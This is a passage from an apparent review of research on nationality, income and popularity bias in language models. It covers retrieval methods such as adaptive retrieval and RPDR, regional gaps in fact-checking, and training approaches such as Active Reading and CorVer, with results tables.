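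Social class also mattered more than nationality in *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which asked four models to explain maths and science problems to students with different profiles. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families, in both India and the United States. On a set of engineering entrance exam questions, GPT-4o mini wrote at a school grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students, 10.68 for low-income Indian students and 11.23 for high-income Americans, so the gap between countries was much smaller than the gap between incomes. Race and caste made no significant difference in most conditions. Family income is a poor guide to what a student can understand, though a simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse.

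On political subjects, a stated nationality can change a model's answers, though seldom in favour of the user's country. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asked models about international conflicts and compared replies to users from different countries. For Qwen3.5-397B, 21% of the comparisons shifted towards the user's country and 9% shifted away from it, a net shift of 12 points. No other model had a significant net shift. Many replies changed without favouring either side, and the paper notes that any change to a prompt can alter a model's reply.

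### Reducing the effect of a cue

An early attempt to remedy nationality bias changed the tone of stories rather than the accuracy of answers. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, a 2019 model, write 100 stories about the people of each of 193 countries. They scored the stories from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), then tried adversarial triggers, which here meant putting "hopeful" or "hardworking" before the nationality in the prompt.

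| Countries grouped by number of internet users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.495 | 0.351 |
| Upper middle | 0.256 | 0.326 |
| Lower middle | 0.241 | 0.422 |
| Low | 0.176 | 0.400 |

The gap of 0.319 between the highest and lowest groups disappeared, and the lowest group ended slightly ahead. The average score for South Sudan rose from −0.728 to 0.170, close to the 0.169 for human-written articles from or about the country. But a prompt about hardworking people leads to a more positive story. The method hides the model's negative associations without removing them, and it gives no reason to expect more accurate answers to factual questions.

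Further training can change a model more directly. Pelosio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Raj and colleagues, who cut measured bias by nearly 40% by training models on prompts that simulate positive contact between social groups. That figure covers several kinds of social bias, not just nationality. Yan and colleagues trained SpanBERT further to predict hidden names. Accuracy after renaming rose from 57.9% to 59.3% on SearchQA, one of their question sets, but fell from 84.9% to 84.3% on another. They measured these changes with American names, so it's unclear whether the training would narrow the gap for Chinese ones.

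Correcting a model's average error doesn't remove differences between countries. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked four models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 Brazilian exam questions from 1 to 10. When they added "students in" and the name of one of seven countries to the prompt, average ratings differed by up to about 0.35 points between countries. They then added a constant to each model's ratings to correct its tendency to rate questions as too easy. The country differences remained because this changed every rating by nearly the same amount. Difficulty can depend on country, since students learn different things, but only Llama 3's ratings were significantly related to the countries' actual reading results.

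Brant and colleagues recommend leaving the country out of such prompts and checking any question whose rating varies widely between countries. Leaving it out is also the simplest remedy for science questions, since a biography can't affect the answer if it isn't in the prompt. This is harder for an assistant that stores details about its users, because a user's country may be irrelevant to a chemistry question but essential to one about tax. Such an assistant could include the country in the prompt only when the answer depends on it. Testers could check that this works by asking the same chemistry questions with the stored profile on and off.

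## Looking answers up and adding training text

A model that can't recall a fact can still answer correctly if a search system supplies a document containing it. Developers can also train models on more text about obscure subjects, or on text in a more useful form. Both approaches improve accuracy on rare facts, but the popularity gap shrinks only if accuracy improves more for obscure subjects than for famous ones.

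### When searching helps

*When Not to Trust Language Models* gave each model one Wikipedia paragraph along with each PopQA question, and tested two search systems for finding the paragraph. BM25 ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Contriever, a dense retriever, uses a neural network to turn the question and every paragraph into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the paragraph whose vector is most similar to the question's.

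With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than davinci-003, a much larger GPT-3 model, did from memory. But searching also caused errors. This table divides davinci-003's results on all PopQA questions by whether it was right with and without Contriever:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
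| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching every time raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it changed 10% of the answers from right to wrong. In those cases the retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer only 14% of the time, compared with 88% when searching helped. An irrelevant paragraph had usually misled the model on a question it could answer from memory. For popular subjects, searching helped little or lowered accuracy.

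Misleading documents can do even more harm. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote documents with features that dense retrievers favour, such as brevity and repeated names. Supplying these documents lowered performance by 34% compared with supplying none.

To avoid harmful searches, the PopQA researchers proposed adaptive retrieval, which searches only when the subject of the question is not very popular:

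1. Take a set of held-out questions and separate them by type, such as questions about directors or birthplaces.
2. For each type, measure accuracy at different levels of popularity, with and without a search.
3. Choose the number of page views that gives the highest overall accuracy if the system searches below it and relies on memory above it.
4. For each new question, look up the subject's page views and compare them with the threshold for that type.

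Here is an invented example for questions about film directors, with equal numbers of questions in each row:

| Monthly page views | Right from memory | Right with search |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 15% | 45% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 25% | 45% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Over 10,000 | 80% | 65% |

Relying on memory gives 42.5% on average and always searching gives 50%. With a threshold of 1,000 views, the average is (45 + 45 + 50 + 80) / 4 = 55%.

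The best real result, 46.5%, came from davinci-003, a 2022 model, using Contriever together with GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage instead of searching. This was 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question the same way. Adaptive retrieval also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less because they needed to search for nearly every question.

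Like PopDebias, adaptive retrieval relies on popularity scores, but it uses them to decide when to search rather than to penalise famous answers. It needs to identify the subject and the type of question, which is easy in PopQA because the questions come from templates. The thresholds depend on the model, and a newer model that can answer more questions from memory would need lower ones. Better search probably matters more than a better threshold, because even choosing perfectly between memory and Contriever would have given correct answers to only 51% of the questions (24 + 10 + 17).

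Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval also weakens the link between accuracy and the number of training documents that cover a fact. They gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs, found by BM25, for each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts, where it was no longer low. When they instead supplied the passage around the correct answer, accuracy was higher for rare facts than for common ones, perhaps because questions about rare facts tend to be simpler.

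BM25 itself was still somewhat better at finding answers that appeared more often in training text. It doesn't learn from that text, so something else must cause the difference, possibly that Wikipedia repeats common facts in more places.

### Search systems and famous namesakes

In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested whether search systems favour famous subjects. They built the AmbER sets, groups of entities that share a name but differ in popularity. For example, Abe Lincoln is the name of both an American president and a jazz trombonist. A question about which instrument Abe Lincoln plays should lead to the trombonist's article, but one search system ranked the president's first.

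The researchers found shared names in Wikidata and used page views to identify the most popular entity in each group. They then wrote questions about facts that apply to only one of them, so each question contains enough information to identify the right one. The collection has 2,093 groups of people and 5,237 groups of other things, such as films and songs. The table shows how often each system ranked the right article first, in percent:

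| Search system | Most popular person | Less popular people | Most popular thing | Less popular things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | 28.2 | 7.3 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| DPR (compares vectors) | 19.6 | 7.9 | 49.2 | 22.2 |
| BLINK (identifies entities) | 40.5 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 |
| Bootleg (identifies entities) | 77.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 49.3 |

Every system did worse on the less popular entities, and the gap in performance tended to grow with the difference in page views. Even Bootleg, the best system, ranked a namesake above the right person in 29% of questions about less popular people, compared with 4% for the most popular ones.

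The gap came from searching for the articles rather than reading them. On questions about things other than people, a model given the right article scored 85 for the most popular entities and 82 for the others. With 20 documents found by DPR, it scored 31 and 20. The questions were clear enough, since people in a small test chose the right article from three candidates at least 98% of the time. But shared names are an especially hard case, and an obscure person with an unusual name should be easier to find.

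TF-IDF only counts words, so its bias can't come from a language model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous subjects may rank higher because they have longer articles.

Dense retrievers have a further source of bias, because they start from a language model that has already learned facts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight of them, including two recent Qwen3 models. For each question they wrote two passages that differed only in the answer, and measured how much more probable the underlying language model found one answer than the other. The retriever favoured the passage with the more probable answer more strongly when this difference was larger, with Pearson correlations ranging from 0.21 to 0.52 and the highest for a Qwen3 model.

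The researchers used only pairs in which the recorded answer was the more probable one, so the preference could be useful on those pairs. But the preference also appeared on questions with several correct answers, where it could hide the less familiar ones. If a user asks who composed the music for an obscure western, the same bias might favour a passage about Morricone. The study didn't measure how famous the answers were, so this remains untested.

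### Training a search system on rare names

Researchers have since made dense retrievers better at rare names. When asked where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever returned an article about John X of Antioch. The first names matched, but the vectors didn't distinguish the numerals well enough. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained Contriever on generated questions about less popular subjects.

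They first created about 86,000 questions from Wikidata facts, using templates similar to PopQA's, and then selected the ones that should be easiest to learn. To do this, they used Contriever to turn each question into a vector, and a second network to reconstruct the text from that vector. They scored the reconstruction by

S = 1 − ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖² / ‖φ(x)‖²

where x is the original text, x̂ is the reconstruction and φ gives the vector of a text. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the vector doesn't distinguish John XIX from John X, the second network can't reliably recover the right name. The researchers kept about 22,000 examples with good reconstructions and trained Contriever to match each question with a passage that answers it.

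The next table shows the percentage of PopQA questions for which the top ten passages included the correct answer. Rare subjects have a frequency of 10 to 100, and frequent ones have a frequency above 10,000.

| Search system | Rare | Middle | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed (a larger dense retriever) | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
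| Contriever trained on random examples | 66.8 | 70.0 | 82.7 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

RPDR reduced the gap between frequent and rare subjects from 28 points to 7. Most of the 22-point gain on rare subjects came from training on generated questions rather than from how they were selected, since a random selection of the same size gained 14.5 points. NV-Embed was better overall than the original Contriever but had a larger gap, so a stronger retriever doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap.

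Better searches also led to better answers. GPT-3.5 answered 22.7% of questions about rare subjects correctly from memory, 29.7% with Contriever and 41.4% with RPDR. Its accuracy on common subjects stayed between 50% and 53%, so the popularity gap fell from 28 points to 11.

These gains may come partly from the similarity between the training questions and PopQA. Zhang and colleagues removed the facts that PopQA tests, but both sets use simple templates. RPDR barely helped on the other test set, EntityQuestions, where GPT-3.5 answered 36.4% of questions about rare subjects correctly with RPDR and 35.9% with plain BM25.

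RPDR still has trouble with names with unusual spellings or characters, such as the Hungarian name Ernő Noskó. Such names accounted for 72% of the 50 errors the researchers examined. The second network can't reconstruct them either, so the selection leaves them out of the training examples. That could create a nationality gap in the search results, although the paper doesn't compare countries. A classifier that sends some questions to BM25 partly solves the problem, raising the success rate on rare subjects from 74.5% to 79.1%.

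### Fact-checking claims from six regions

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested whether looking things up narrows regional gaps in fact-checking. They collected 600 claims, half true and half false, with 100 from each of six regions. Three models from 2024 labelled each claim true, false or unclear, first from memory, then as agents that could look up Wikipedia articles repeatedly, and finally with the news article or fact-check that settled the claim.

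The table shows accuracy in percent. "North" covers North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and "South" covers Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

| Model | Information available | North | South | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Memory only | 74.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| | Wikipedia agent | 42.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| | Correct article | 99.7 | 97.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Memory only | 92.0 | 77.7 | 14.3 |
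| | Wikipedia agent | 63.0 | 34.0 | 29.0 |
| | Correct article | 99.0 | 98.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Memory only | 89.0 | 75.3 | 13.7 |
| | Wikipedia agent | 88.3 | 72.0 | 16.3 |
| | Correct article | 99.7 | 98.3 | 1.4 |

With access to Wikipedia, the gap doubled for Claude, grew slightly for Llama and stayed about the same for GPT-4o. Supplying the correct article almost eliminated the gap, but that article usually states the verdict outright, so this condition shows only what a perfect search could achieve.

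The researchers' description of GPT-4o and Claude as worse than random guessing when they used Wikipedia is misleading, because "unclear" counted as an error. GPT-4o called 396 claims unclear with Wikipedia, up from 184 without it, while its wrong true-or-false verdicts fell from 26 to 7. When it chose true or false, it was right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% without. Claude was right 92% of the time in both cases. The models apparently began answering "unclear" when Wikipedia didn't mention a claim, which is reasonable for a fact-checker. The larger gap for Claude may therefore mean that it answered "unclear" more often for claims from the South, but the paper doesn't report unclear answers by region.

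### When the source is missing

A search can close a regional gap only if it has access to comparable sources for each region. In the WorldBench test, web search nearly eliminated one model's gap between rich and poor countries, probably because the World Bank publishes the same statistics for almost every country. Wikipedia covers local news much less evenly.

Even when a local source exists, a search system may not find it. The page has to stay online and be open to automated programs, and the search system has to handle its language and the spelling of its names. Coelho and colleagues had to replace 48 of their 600 articles because the pages were inaccessible or nearly empty, and copied some others by hand because the websites blocked automated access. A better ranking method also can't find sources that exist only on paper, and Badhe and colleagues note that some regions digitised their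 historical records late or unevenly.

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often missing sources matter. Its system answers questions about images by searching Wikipedia and Wikidata. Accuracy was 74.3% for entities with over 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. Among 1,200 errors, 26% concerned entities missing from the system's collection. In another 12%, the search missed an entity that was present, and in 8% the system found the right document but gave a wrong answer.

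The paper attributes the popularity gap to the collection because a second system had a similar gap. But both systems could have the same weakness, and obscure entities may also be harder to recognise in images. A model can also fail to use search results, as when Llama 4 Maverick left out authors whose names were in the prompt.

This system and RPDR both search a fixed collection. Current assistants can search the live web several times before answering, so their popularity gap may be smaller. Testers could measure it by asking assistants the PopQA questions with web search on and off and comparing accuracy at each level of page views.

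### Adding and rewriting training text

Collecting more web text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text and found that they covered the same facts to similar degrees, with Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts for TriviaQA questions. A new collection made in the same way would therefore repeat much the same facts. But trivia questions mostly concern facts that are well documented in English, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from adding sources such as Bolivian newspapers.

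Developers can instead change the balance of the text they already have. When Chan and colleagues made countries appear equally often, their small models' bias towards familiar countries became much weaker. Repeating a source is a common but inefficient way to teach the facts in it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model on one statement of a fact for eight times as long did not improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others.

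Rewriting the text in different forms works better. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, asked a model to suggest ways to study each document, such as making a timeline, linking it to related facts or writing quiz questions. The model then carried out each suggestion, and the researchers used the resulting text for training. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 3,449 difficult questions from SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia:

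| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Repeating the original articles | 15.9% |
| Paraphrasing them | 25.7% |
| Generating questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, with the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

Active Reading matched the result of supplying the right article, partly because the small model had difficulty using the article. A larger Llama model scored 90.6% when given the article. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that generated questions may help models use facts they have stored, which would fit the evidence that many rare facts are stored but hard to recall.

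This first test was favourable because the training articles made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia and were all relevant to the questions. Accuracy fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many articles. They recovered it by making larger changes to the model at each training step and mixing in much more ordinary text. The ordinary text also restored performance on Natural Questions, which the larger changes had reduced.

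They then generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles and trained WikiExpert, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on SimpleQA. Small models can evidently store many more facts than they learn in ordinary training, but achieving this took an enormous amount of text about a single encyclopedia. They didn't separate the results by popularity, so the results don't show whether the popularity gap narrowed.

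Rewriting that doesn't target particular facts produces smaller gains. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten web pages to the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its general knowledge score from 51.3% to 54.3%.

Extra training can also fail for the rarest entities. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on documents about selected entities. The models briefly learned new facts about frequently mentioned entities but little or nothing about rare ones. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that extra training on biomedical terms helped most with medium-frequency terms. Neither study used Active Reading, so more varied text might have produced better results.

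Saving computation during training can make a model worse at learning rare facts without developers noticing. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compares models trained with 4-bit numbers, which require less computation, with models trained with 16-bit numbers. In tests on synthetic facts, the 4-bit version's prediction error (loss) was 0.67 to 0.85 higher for facts seen one to four times, so it typically gave the correct token about half the probability that the 16-bit version did. For facts seen at least 32 times, the increase was no more than 0.07. Averaged over the training text, it was 0.04, because common facts dominate the average.

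### Rewarding statements that match a corpus

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to improve factual recall. Their method, CorVer, splits each answer and the reasoning before it into sentences. A small program picks out a subject and an object from each sentence and counts how often they appear close together in Wikipedia:

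| Times the pair appears together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The model also gets a reward if its final answer is correct. The counts only roughly indicate whether a sentence is true. In a sample of 700 sentences, 81% of those whose pair appeared at least 20 times were correct, compared with 24% of those whose pair never appeared.

CorVer improved accuracy on all five sets of factual questions for all six models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike retrieval, it needs no documents when the model answers a question. On PopQA, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters from 18.5% to 26.3%. Without the rewards for matching Wikipedia, accuracy rose to only 20.1%.

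However, the popularity gap widened. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of PopQA questions and 7.0 points for the least popular quarter. By contrast, letting GPT-5 think before answering narrowed its gap. CorVer's rewards may partly explain the difference, because they penalise true statements about subjects that Wikipedia rarely mentions. A correct statement about a Bolivian poet with a very short article could easily receive a penalty, while a similar statement about a famous Dutch poet receives a reward. Fan and colleagues could test this by removing the penalty for pairs that never appear and comparing the results by both popularity and country.
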